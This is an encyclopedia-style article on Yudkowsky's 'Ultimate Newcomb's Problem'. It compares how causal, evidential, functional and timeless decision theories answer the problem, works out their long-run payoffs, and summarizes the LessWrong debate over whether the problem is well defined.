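# The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

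## The problem and where it came from

The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, posted it on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2013. A player sees a number that a very reliable predictor chose based on what it expected the player to do. A lottery whose draw doesn't depend on the player has produced the same number. One bank pays if the number is prime, and another pays more if it is composite. The player can't tell which it is and must take either one box or two. Two long-standing rival theories of rational choice give different answers to the original Newcomb's problem but the same answer to this one, while a newer theory gives a different answer.

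### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Laboratory in California, stated the original puzzle in 1960 and never published it, according to Benford (2010), who worked with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss it in print and credited it to Newcomb (*Newcomb's problem*, lecture notes). Newcomb himself would take just the one box, since he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over which answer it is.

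Yudkowsky retold the puzzle in an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, with the characters he would use again in 2013. Omega, a highly reliable predictor, sets down two boxes and leaves. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted one-boxing, and it has been right on all 100 occasions so far. The argument for two-boxing is that box B is already full or empty, so taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave with $1 million, while two-boxers leave with $1,000.

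Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice does not cause the contents of box B, so CDT recommends two-boxing in the original problem. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given everything observed. One-boxing is excellent news about box B, so EDT recommends one-boxing. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes CDT as the dominant theory among working decision theorists and EDT as its traditional rival.

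Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, assuming that accurate predictions of that output change with it. Omega can predict well only by working out what the player's procedure will produce, so the prediction and the choice depend on the same computation. An agent following FDT therefore one-boxes in the original problem. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, doubts that he, as a whole person, controls the past, but he thinks that his decision procedure controls what follows from each place where it runs, possibly including inside a predictor. The name FDT dates from 2017, so the people who argued over the 2013 post spoke of its predecessor, timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky had built that theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* by extending causal models to treat the decision-maker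 as one of several correlated computations.

### The set-up

*The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* keeps Omega and the two boxes but replaces the hidden million in box B with a visible number, such as 1033. Box A again holds a visible $1,000. The Bank of Omega pays the player $1 million if the number is prime and nothing if it is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). Omega puts a prime in box B when it predicts one-boxing and a composite when it predicts two-boxing. Omega has predicted correctly in 99.9% of earlier cases.

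A screen nearby shows a number drawn at random by a separate lottery. The lottery pays $2 million if its number is composite and nothing if it is prime, whatever the player does about the boxes. Both banks pay what they owe, so the player doesn't have to choose between the two games. Today the screen also shows 1033. The player went through a few thousand rounds before Omega's number and the lottery's number matched. Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's, but it knew the lottery's number when it made its prediction, and its predictions are also right in 99.9% of matches. The player has two minutes and no calculator, and a trolley will run over anyone who tries to factor the number.

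Most of these details close off some way of dodging the question. The Bank of Omega pays according to whether a number is prime, rather than by leaving cash in a box, so a single number can determine both payments. When the two numbers match, the player receives Omega's million if the number is prime and the lottery prize if it is composite, but never both. In an ordinary round the numbers differ, and a one-boxer who also wins the lottery collects $3 million in total. The lottery draws its number at random and pays regardless of the player's choice, so nothing the player does in the room can cause a lottery win.

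A single match in thousands of rounds is an unremarkable coincidence. If it had happened in the first round, a player might reasonably have suspected that Omega had copied the number off the screen or that somebody had rigged the draw.

The clause about Omega's accuracy on matches prevents a player from exploiting how rare matches are. Suppose matches turn up once in 2,000 rounds. Omega could then get every one of them wrong and still keep its 99.9% record, because those failures would make up only 0.05% of all rounds. Without the clause, a player might adopt the policy (a rule that fixes the choice for every situation the player might see) of two-boxing only on a match, and expect to catch Omega out. Yudkowsky may have added the clause after the first readers responded. One commenter complained that the problem did not specify whether Omega had predicted the lottery's number, then found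 the answer in a parallel discussion on Facebook, and another referred to "Eliezer's clarifications" on these points. The clause is slightly hard to reconcile with the remark that Omega chooses independently of the lottery, and some readers doubted that the set-up is consistent at all.

Omega's small error rate keeps every combination of choice and number possible. If Omega were infallible, a two-boxer in front of a prime would be a contradiction. At 99.9% it is merely a rare event, with a payoff like any other. On a match there are four possible totals:

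| Choice | The number is prime | The number is composite |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $2,001,000 |

Two-boxing adds $1,000 whether the number is prime or composite. A composite number is worth $1 million more than a prime, whatever the player chooses, because the lottery pays twice what Omega does. Since Omega is so accurate, nearly everyone who sees matching numbers either one-boxes with a prime and gets $1,000,000 or two-boxes with a composite and gets $2,001,000. In the original problem, the same accuracy means that one-boxers nearly always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000. So the old taunt that two-boxers can't be very rational if they aren't rich seems at first to apply to one-boxers instead.

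All this depends on the player not knowing whether the number is prime. A player who knew it was prime would have already lost the lottery and would be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while one who knew it was composite would have already won and would be choosing between $2,000,000 and $2,001,000. In either case the lottery would no longer affect the choice, leaving a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player knows what box B pays. The time limit and the trolley keep the player from working out whether the number is prime, though the player can still see that the two numbers are equal.

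### The number 1033

The number 1033 is prime, as some readers of the post quickly showed. Since 33² is 1089, if 1033 were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than 31. It ends in 3, so 2 and 5 don't divide it, and its digits add up to 7, so 3 doesn't either. One commenter ruled out 7, 11 and 13 together. Their product is 1001, so any of them that divided 1033 would also divide the difference, 32, and none does. Another commenter ruled out the remaining primes by writing 1033 as a sum of two numbers, only one of which is divisible by the prime being tested. For example, 1033 is 1020 + 13, and 17 divides 1020 but not 13. The sums 950 + 83, 1010 + 23, 870 + 163 and 940 + 93 rule out 19, 23, 29 and 31 in the same way.

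The commenter who did the arithmetic reasonably pointed out that no factor of 1033 appears in this procedure, so the trolley might not hit the player. Another took the ban to cover any attempt to find out for sure whether the number is prime, which must be the intended reading, since otherwise the ban would achieve nothing. A tidier fix, also from the discussion, would be to show the player only an encrypted version of the number, to which only Omega and the lottery's operators hold the key.

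Omega picks primes when it expects one-boxing, and 1033 is prime, so it must have predicted that this player would one-box. The lottery has paid nothing. If the player two-boxes, Omega has made one of its rare mistakes, and the player leaves with $1,001,000 instead of the $2,001,000 that two-boxers usually get when the numbers match. But the player doesn't know that 1033 is prime and may not reason from it. The word "say" also marks 1033 as an example, and the question is meant to have the same answer for any number that the player cannot classify in time. Readers who look the number up before deciding are answering an easier question, about what to do with a known prime.

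### Author, date and the question of parody

The LessWrong archive page *Games for Rationalists* lists the post under Yudkowsky's name and dates it 10 September 2013. Later writers on the site also credit him. A user called linkhyrule5 posted a sequel the same day, *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, which links to the original. In it, linkhyrule5 asks whether the answer changes if Omega promises that the player's reasoning in this game will play no part in its simulations for any other game.

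Yudkowsky's post appeared during a workshop on the foundations of decision theory, which MIRI (2013) had announced for 7 to 13 September. The participants included Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, and the latter two had both written on problems of this type. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a participant's account, describes work there on the related problem of how an agent should act when its payoff depends on a mathematical fact it has not calculated, such as a digit of pi. Whether 1033 is prime is the same sort of fact for the player.

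Even so, some readers understandably took the post for a joke. Its trolley comes from the "Ultimate Trolley Problem", a parody of the ethical dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, and Yudkowsky's title echoes that name. One commenter said that most of the others had missed that this was a parody too. Someone at the MIRI workshop replied that "the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem is not a parody", and the first commenter conceded the mistake. According to another comment, the title did begin as a joke. The impression lasted anyway. When *Newcomb's Lottery Problem* (Heighn, 2022) offered a variant with a different lottery, a commenter named Dagon recalled taking the original as "mostly a joke" that added nothing of theoretical interest to the standard problem. The workshop participant was better placed to know, so the title and the trolley were probably jokes attached to a serious question.

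### Soares's restatement

Readers today may well know the problem from a shorter version by Soares, posted on LessWrong on 31 October 2021 as *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*. Soares wrote it in an email exchange, and someone else posted it with Soares's revisions. He credits the problem to "Eliezer" and recommends it as "a rare decision problem where EDT and CDT agree, but disagree with FDT".

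Soares keeps the 2013 payoffs but calls the boxes small and big and the number X. Omicron now runs the lottery, choosing a number at random each day and paying $2 million if it is composite. Today Omicron happens to have chosen X. Soares omits the trolley, the countdown and the calculator, and stipulates that the player is unsure whether X is prime. He also replaces the few thousand earlier rounds with the words "each day", and drops Omega's 99.9% record, leaving its reliability implicit.

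Yudkowsky's post ends by asking which boxes the reader would take and offers no solution. Soares sets out how followers of each theory would reason and compares their average earnings. To do that, he has to settle how often Omega produces a match when it can, which the 2013 wording leaves open. For clarity, he assumes that it always does.

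## What the three decision theories recommend

When the numbers match, followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes, and followers of FDT take one. CDT and EDT agree here, but their calculations have almost nothing in common. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a formula for each theory, and applying all three to a match helps show how they differ.

### The formulas

Under all three theories, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities the agent uses.

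EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's degrees of belief. Here, the observation x is that Omega's number and the lottery's number are both 1033. OBS is what the agent observes, ACT is what the agent does, and a is an available act, either one-boxing or two-boxing. V is the value of the outcome in dollars. E is the probability-weighted average of V, the vertical bar means "given", and argmaxₐ gives the act a with the largest average.

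G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. CDT's arrows represent causation, while FDT's also represent logical and mathematical dependence. The operator do(...), from Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning, sets a variable to a value, recalculates every variable that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of its own formula. On the left it is the recommended act, and inside the brackets it names a variable in the agent's model for the output of the agent's procedure on those inputs. The formula isn't circular, because an agent can have a variable for its output without yet knowing the value.

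### Causal decision theory

Let q be the player's credence (degree of belief) that 1033 is prime, after seeing the match. Neither number lies downstream of the act, so do(ACT = a) leaves q alone. The two options are then worth:

- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $2,000,000 = $2,000,000 − q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $2,001,000 = $2,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

Under CDT, two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every q, so a follower of CDT doesn't need to know how common primes are. One commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* felt unable to answer properly without knowing how common they are among odd numbers, and another tried to estimate their frequency around 1033.

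Players who know that they follow CDT can still estimate q. They expect to two-box and know that Omega expected this too, so they should put q at about 0.001. They then value two-boxing at $2,000,000 and one-boxing at $1,999,000.

### Evidential decision theory

EDT conditions on both the act and the match. Omega is right in 99.9% of matches, so given a match, the number is prime with probability 0.999 if the agent one-boxes and composite with probability 0.999 if the agent two-boxes.

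- One-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000
- Two-boxing: 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000

A commenter did the same calculation in 2013 and chose both boxes. EDT and CDT assign exactly the same value to two-boxing, but their values for one-boxing, which neither recommends, differ by $998,000. According to CDT, a player who one-boxed would probably still have a composite number and would only have given up $1,000. According to EDT, one-boxing would be very bad news, because it would mean that the number is almost certainly prime and the lottery prize is lost.

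Changing the payoffs can make CDT and EDT disagree. If taking box A cost the player $1,000 instead of paying it, CDT would switch to one-boxing, while EDT would still two-box. If the lottery paid only $500,000, a prime would be the better news, so EDT would switch to one-boxing, while CDT would still two-box for the extra $1,000. In the original Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the better news, but two-boxing gains the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky's lottery makes a composite number the better news, so two-boxing brings both the better news and the extra $1,000.

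The EDT calculations assume that Omega is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The post gives only one figure for all matches, so a player who almost never one-boxes could in principle find any mixture of primes and composites when they do. One commenter wanted separate figures for this reason. Separate figures would make little difference to the recommendation, because EDT recommends one-boxing only if a prime is more likely given two-boxing than given one-boxing, by more than a tenth of a percentage point, which would require Omega to be slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

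In a related dispute, a commenter on *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* objected that EDT's answer is undetermined because the problem never says how Omega decides whether to produce a match, which the agent needs to know to compute its probabilities. The reply was that EDT gives the same answer under any particular mechanism. That seems right provided that matches can happen to this agent and that Omega stays reliable when they do. If Omega never showed a match to followers of EDT, they would be conditioning on an event with probability zero, and their expected utilities would be undefined.

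EDT's verdict also depends on counting only the money from the current round. A 2013 commenter argued that EDT would recommend one-boxing to someone with many rounds still to play, because one-boxing now is evidence of one-boxing later, and habitual one-boxers do well.

### Functional decision theory

FDT's formula has no "OBS = x" after the bar and uses the observation only to choose which variable to set. A player who sees a match sets the variable for their procedure's output on seeing a match, while a player who sees two different numbers sets another variable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as changing the point of intervention instead of updating on the evidence.

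An arrow runs from the output to Omega's prediction and from there to Omega's number, but none runs from the output to the lottery's number. So the player holds the lottery's number fixed, without knowing whether it is prime, and works out what would happen under each output. For simplicity, we ignore Omega's rare errors and assume that the player one-boxes whenever the numbers differ.

| The lottery's number | Output on a match: one-box | Output on a match: two-box |
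|---|---|---|
| Composite | Omega picks a prime, so there is no match: $3,000,000 | Omega may pick the same composite: $2,001,000 |
| Prime | Omega picks a prime, perhaps the same one: $1,000,000 | Omega picks a different prime: $1,000,000 |

If the lottery's number is composite, the output "two-box" loses $999,000 whenever Omega uses it to produce a match. If the lottery's number is prime, the output makes no difference. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

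This is somewhat odd, because the player sees that the numbers match but compares rounds in which they mostly don't. Soares accepts this oddity. When a reader argued that two-boxing would make the number composite, Soares replied that the equality of the two numbers isn't robust. He said that when the reader imagines a different choice, the number in the box should change and the lottery's number should stay the same, so the two would usually no longer match.

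### Which feature of FDT does the work

FDT differs from CDT in letting predictions vary with the agent's output and in not holding the observation fixed. An agent could have either feature without the other, so the one-boxing verdict may not be due entirely to the treatment of predictions.

| How the agent compares its options | Holding the match fixed | Choosing a policy before seeing any numbers |
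|---|---|---|
| By their causal effects, once Omega has predicted | Two-box | Two-box |
| By how good they would be as news | Two-box | One-box |
| As outputs of its own procedure | Two-box | One-box |

Every entry in the middle column is two-boxing, even for an agent that intervenes on its own output. If such an agent sets its output to "one-box" but holds fixed that the numbers match, then Omega's number is almost certainly prime, so the lottery's number is too, and the agent calculates the same payoffs as EDT.

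In the right-hand column, the agent chooses a policy before seeing whether the numbers match. An evidential agent then treats one-boxing as good news about Omega's number but not about the lottery number, which is drawn at random. Always one-boxing is worth about $997,000 a round more than always two-boxing, and two-boxing only on a match is no better than always one-boxing, for the reasons in the earlier table. So EDT's usual formula recommends one-boxing if the agent applies it to policies before seeing the numbers, instead of to acts afterward.

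If Omega has already made its prediction, CDT recommends two-boxing even to an agent that chooses early, because both numbers are already fixed and taking both boxes adds $1,000. If the agent can commit to a policy before Omega predicts, that policy helps cause the prediction, so CDT recommends one-boxing too.

One 2013 commenter asked whether EDT would tell a player to commit to two-boxing in advance or only recommends it to someone "thrust into the scenario", and wondered whether the latter would be "a huge problem". EDT recommends two-boxing only to someone already in the scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares think this sort of reversal is a serious fault, arguing that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. They also object that an evidential agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. Here it would pay somebody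 to cover the lottery screen, since it would one-box if it couldn't tell that the numbers matched. Defenders of updating can reply that a plan made in ignorance doesn't bind someone who has since learned more, and I don't think the formulas can settle that disagreement.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they would prefer FDT to choose among whole policies rather than single acts, though this makes no difference to the problems in their paper. It doesn't seem to matter here either, since one-boxing every time is already the best policy.

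### Timeless decision theory

Readers of the original post asked what timeless decision theory (TDT), FDT's predecessor, would recommend. One commenter wrote that CDT two-boxes, EDT two-boxes in a final game, and TDT one-boxes because "the always one box strategy has the highest payout", but was unsure of having the terminology right. This is a good argument for adopting a one-boxing policy, but it doesn't show that TDT chooses among policies.

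It would have been hard to show, because Yudkowsky had described the core of TDT only informally. The agent works out how good the world would be if this very computation returned each possible output, then returns the best one. Yudkowsky put off the formal algorithm because he wanted to add further steps. The informal version does not specify how to treat a fact the agent has already observed.

Gary Drescher had identified a problem at this same point in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, posted in February 2010. In his example, a predictor determines whether the agent would one-box on seeing a million dollars, and separately whether a distant digit of pi is zero. The agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero. The predictor supplies the million if exactly one of these is true, so one-boxers get it with probability 0.9 and two-boxers with probability 0.1.

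When the agent sees the million, it knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. If it supposes that it two-boxes, it can infer that the digit of pi is zero, which explains why the million is there. If TDT counts everything the agent can infer from its output as depending on that output, the agent will treat the digit as under its control and take the extra $1,000, even though agents that do this usually find no million.

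The primality of 1033 can mislead a TDT agent in the same way. If the agent holds both displayed numbers fixed, it can reason that if it two-boxes, 1033 is composite and the lottery pays, so it two-boxes. If it instead treats the match as a joint result of Omega's choice and the lottery's draw, it reasons that a different decision would change Omega's number and break the match, so it one-boxes.

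In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky called this an unfinished part of the theory. He leaned towards treating mathematical knowledge gained by looking at the physical world differently from knowledge gained by proof, so that changing the imagined output wouldn't change the digit. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold up. For example, it is unclear which kind of knowledge someone gains when an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true. TDT probably does one-box if Yudkowsky's preferred repair works, but the commenters assumed the repair.

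FDT's formula avoids the ambiguity by taking the graph G as an input, so someone has to draw the graph first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, the right graph looks fairly obvious and has no arrow from the player to the random lottery.

### How rare is the agreement?

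Soares called it "rare" for CDT and EDT to agree with each other and disagree with FDT. In 2021, a commenter named Vanessa asked what made the problem special, given that the same thing happens in a noisy version of the transparent Newcomb problem. She had a point, since Soares's own 2017 paper with Yudkowsky contains several examples of this pattern.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1 million. Once in the city, a follower of CDT would not pay, because paying would gain them nothing. A follower of EDT would not pay either, because being $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. A follower of FDT would pay, and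 so gets the lift.

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, lets the agent see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Given a full box B, CDT and EDT both value two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. FDT doesn't hold the full box fixed. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and an agent that would take the $1,000 on finding box B empty, FDT values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000. (The expression printed in the paper does include "OBS = full", but the calculation beneath it also counts cases in which the box is empty.)

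The paper's "mechanical blackmail" has the same pattern. A blackmailer who predicts that the victim will pay starts a program that will publish ruinous information unless the victim sends $1,000. CDT and EDT recommend paying, while FDT recommends refusing. The agreement between CDT and EDT is therefore rare mainly compared with the older textbook cases, where they usually disagree. It arises easily when an agent sees the result of a prediction before acting.

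One 2013 commenter, wedrifid, called Yudkowsky's problem roughly "transparent Newcomb's problem combined with some redundant words", though he later came to appreciate it. He had been using his own version, in which Omega fills the big box as usual 99.99% of the time and does the reverse in the remaining 0.01%, and the player finds the box empty. He would still leave the $1,000, accepting a loss in one round out of 10,000 to get $1 million in the others. He thought it would be odd to two-box in his version but one-box in Yudkowsky's when the numbers match.

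By contrast, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that two-boxing is rational in the transparent case because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do it leave with only $1,000. His reasoning also applies when the numbers match, since two-boxing adds $1,000 whether the number is prime or composite. This supports CDT's argument for two-boxing but not EDT's.

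The lottery changes why EDT recommends two-boxing. In the transparent problem, an EDT agent knows what box B holds, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the money, and it two-boxes for the same $1,000 as a CDT agent. When the numbers match, the EDT agent doesn't know what the number is worth, and it prefers two-boxing almost entirely because of what that choice would reveal. If two-boxing meant giving up the $1,000 in box A and paying a fee, the EDT agent would still pay up to $998,000, while a CDT agent would refuse any fee.

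## Which choice earns more, and under what assumptions

If Omega predicts accurately, no policy earns more over many rounds than always one-boxing, as followers of FDT do. Followers of CDT two-box in every round and earn about $1 million less per round. Followers of EDT one-box in ordinary rounds, as in the original Newcomb's problem, and two-box only when the numbers match. How much this costs them depends on how often Omega produces a match when it has the choice, which the 2013 post doesn't specify.

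### OneBoxBot and ConditionalBot

A commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* compared two simple programs: OneBoxBot, which always one-boxes, and ConditionalBot, which two-boxes only when the numbers match. Neither program affects the lottery, so the commenter compared their earnings given the same kind of lottery number, ignoring Omega's rare errors.

If the lottery's number is prime, both bots get $1,000,000. Omega can't give ConditionalBot the same prime, because ConditionalBot would two-box on seeing the match and the prediction would be wrong. Omega therefore gives it a different prime. If the lottery's number is composite, OneBoxBot gets $3,000,000. ConditionalBot gets the same amount if Omega gives it a prime, but only $2,001,000 if Omega gives it the lottery's number. ConditionalBot therefore never earns more than OneBoxBot and sometimes earns $999,000 less.

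Another commenter thought that most newcomers to such problems fail to treat people as bots. To Omega, a player is an algorithm with an output for every input, including inputs that Omega decides not to supply. How a player would choose if the numbers matched can therefore affect Omega's number even in rounds where the player doesn't see a match.

The same reasoning applies to every other policy. When Omega is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 from Omega's game and a two-boxer gets $1,000, whatever led to the choice. The lottery pays equally often under every policy. OneBoxBot gets the $1,000,000 every time, so no other policy can earn more.

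### The long-run averages

Let p be the chance that the lottery's number is composite, and let m be the chance that Omega matches a composite lottery number when the player's policy allows it. The average earnings per round are then:

- Always one-box (FDT): $1,000,000 + $2,000,000 × p. Omega always pays, and the lottery pays with probability p.
- Two-box only on a match (EDT): $1,000,000 + $2,000,000 × p − $999,000 × p × m. The player loses $999,000 whenever the lottery draws a composite and Omega matches it.
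- Always two-box (CDT): $2,000,000 × p + $1,000. Omega never pays, so the player gets the $1,000 in box A and any lottery prize.

FDT earns $999,000 a round more than CDT for every p and m. EDT earns $999,000 less than FDT for each match its follower sees, and its follower sees a match in a fraction p × m of rounds. Omega's errors change little: at a rate of 0.1%, they cost the constant one-boxer an average of $1,000 a round and give the constant two-boxer an extra $1,000, which narrows the gap between them to $997,000.

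In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, Omega produces a match whenever it can, so m = 1 and EDT's average becomes $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 × p. One 2013 commenter instead used p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and got averages of $2 million for always one-boxing, $1.95 million for two-boxing only on a match, and $1.001 million for always two-boxing. The formulas give the same results after rounding.

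Someone objected that matches in the post turn up only once in several thousand rounds, far less often than in this example. Another commenter proposed a mechanism that fits the post better. The lottery draws at random from a pool with equal numbers of primes and hard-to-factor composites. Omega lists every number that would make its prediction come true, given the lottery's draw, and picks one at random. Suppose the pool has 1,000 of each. When the lottery draws a composite, Omega's list for ConditionalBot contains all 1,000 primes and that one composite, so m is 1/1,001. ConditionalBot then sees a match about once in 2,000 rounds, which costs it about $499 a round on average.

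| Omega's behavior, with p = 0.5 | Always one-box (FDT) | Two-box only on a match (EDT) | Always two-box (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches whenever it can (m = 1) | $2,000,000 | $1,500,500 | $1,001,000 |
| Matches one time in ten (m = 0.1) | $2,000,000 | $1,950,050 | $1,001,000 |
| Picks at random from its list (m = 1/1,001) | $2,000,000 | $1,999,501 | $1,001,000 |
| Never matches a composite (m = 0) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

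### Is the problem well defined?

Several readers doubted that anyone could calculate such averages, because they thought the problem was contradictory or incomplete. The post states that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's, but this can't be strictly true against ConditionalBot. If the lottery draws every number equally often and Omega ignores the draw, matches will contain the same mix of primes and composites as Omega's numbers in general. But to predict ConditionalBot accurately, Omega needs primes in nearly all ordinary rounds and composites in nearly all matches, so it has to take the lottery's number into account, at least slightly. The commenter who proposed picking from a list conceded this, but thought the result "looks independent enough for the spirit of the post".

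Another commenter got stuck trying to write the problem as a computer program. To simulate the player, Omega has to supply everything the player will see, including the number that Omega will choose based on that simulation. Someone replied that Omega can search for a number that makes its prediction come true. If a player one-boxes on even numbers and two-boxes on odd ones, for example, Omega can show them 1035, which is odd and composite. Without the lottery, the search fails only against someone who two-boxes on every prime and one-boxes on every composite, and the trolley is there to stop players from working out whether the number is prime. The objector accepted this and agreed that no policy beats always one-boxing, but still thought that leaving such gaps in decision problems leads only to confusion.

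Versions of Newcomb's problem where the player can see the money have a similar difficulty. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls them "not entirely coherent". No prediction can be right about a player who takes both boxes on seeing the million and only one on seeing an empty box, while every prediction is right about a player who does the reverse. Yudkowsky's problem mostly avoids unpredictable players by hiding whether the number is prime. It still allows more than one correct prediction, since Omega can be right about ConditionalBot with either a prime or the lottery's composite, and m describes how often Omega picks the composite.

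A reader of Soares's version thought he had found a contradiction when the lottery draws a prime and the player follows EDT. If Omega shows the same prime, the player two-boxes. If Omega shows a composite, the numbers differ, so the player one-boxes. Omega's prediction is wrong in both cases. The reply was that Omega can avoid this by showing a different prime.

Earnings also depend on how Omega uses its freedom to choose a number. One 2013 commenter imagined a generous "Nicemega", which never makes the numbers match, and a hostile "Meanmega", which picks its number to pay out as little as possible. Against Nicemega, ConditionalBot earns the same as OneBoxBot because it never gets the chance to two-box. Meanmega matches every composite it can, as in Soares's calculation. Another reader asked how many rounds without a match a player should see before ruling out Meanmega and starting to two-box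 on matches. No number of rounds would justify the switch, because it gains nothing even against Nicemega.

The description also allows for Omega never showing a match to followers of CDT. One critic of Soares's version argued that it would then be impossible to evaluate how CDT does in the scenario. Soares agreed that the problem isn't fully specified, but replied that the missing information doesn't change the order of the theories, "except to collapse the rankings in some edge cases".

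The formulas support him. FDT's lead over EDT is $999,000 × p × m, and EDT's lead over CDT is $999,000 × (1 − p × m), so neither lead can be negative. EDT ties with FDT if Omega never matches a composite or the lottery never draws one. It ties with CDT only if the lottery always draws a composite and Omega always matches it. The ranking also holds if Omega treats each kind of player differently, because m appears only in EDT's formula. A CDT player who never sees a match still averages $2,000,000 × p + $1,000, though the average for such players on matches is then undefined. Soares slightly overstated FDT's advantage when he told another reader that its reasoning wins more "in all cases", since FDT and EDT earn the same whenever the lottery's number is prime.

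### Why Omega's accuracy on matches matters

These results depend on the post's stipulation that Omega is also right in 99.9% of matches. Without it, Omega could ignore the lottery and give ConditionalBot a prime every time. Every match would then involve a prime, so ConditionalBot would two-box and collect $1,001,000. That is $1,000 more than OneBoxBot gets with the same numbers, or about 50 cents a round if one round in 2,000 is a match. Because matches are so rare, Omega's overall accuracy would still be 99.95%.

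The argument for one-boxing holds even if Omega is far less accurate than the problem stipulates. Each match that Omega predicts correctly costs ConditionalBot $999,000, and each one it gets wrong earns ConditionalBot an extra $1,000. ConditionalBot therefore loses out if Omega predicts more than one match in 1,000 correctly.

### Judging by matches or by all rounds

Two-boxers can still cite their earnings when the numbers match. One 2013 commenter couldn't see why two-boxing was a bad decision when 99.9% of two-boxers end up with twice as much as one-boxers. Another argued that OneBoxBot and ConditionalBot follow policies that differ only when the numbers match, and that ConditionalBot's policy must be better because it pays more in that case.

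OneBoxBot and ConditionalBot see their matches in different rounds, so comparing only their matches is misleading. Suppose each plays 2,000 rounds with the same lottery numbers, half of them prime, and that Omega picks from its list as before. Each bot can expect about one match. OneBoxBot's match comes when the lottery has drawn a prime and pays nothing, so it gets $1,000,000. ConditionalBot sees a different prime in that round and also gets $1,000,000. ConditionalBot's match comes when the lottery has drawn a composite and pays out, so it gets $2,001,000, but OneBoxBot gets $3,000,000 in the same round. Over the 2,000 rounds, OneBoxBot earns $4 billion and ConditionalBot earns $999,000 less, even though ConditionalBot gets $1,001,000 more in its match than OneBoxBot gets in its own.

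Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a close parallel called XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true and sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But paying doesn't keep termites away. People disposed to pay get termites as often as anyone else, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the letter comes. EDT recommends paying, while CDT and FDT recommend refusing. A follower of CDT who refuses can't consistently defend two-boxing by pointing out that two-boxers are richer when the numbers match.

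A better argument for CDT is that taking box A adds $1,000 whatever the numbers are. Two-boxing is therefore said to *dominate* one-boxing, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better with everything else held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this depends on what is held fixed. If Omega's number stays the same, two-boxing dominates. If only the lottery's number stays the same and Omega's varies with the player's output, a policy of always one-boxing is never worse than one of two-boxing when the numbers match, and is sometimes $999,000 better. They conclude that dominance can't settle the dispute neutrally, and prefer to judge theories by how much their followers earn on average over many repetitions of a problem.

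By that standard, a correct decision can turn out badly in a particular case. A one-boxer who sees a match has almost certainly lost the lottery and also leaves $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result, since FDT sometimes prescribes an act that earns little given what the agent has observed. The commenter who had asked about the 99.9% eventually accepted it too, concluding that a winning decision theory can prescribe a losing decision.

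### Can a winning policy recommend an irrational act?

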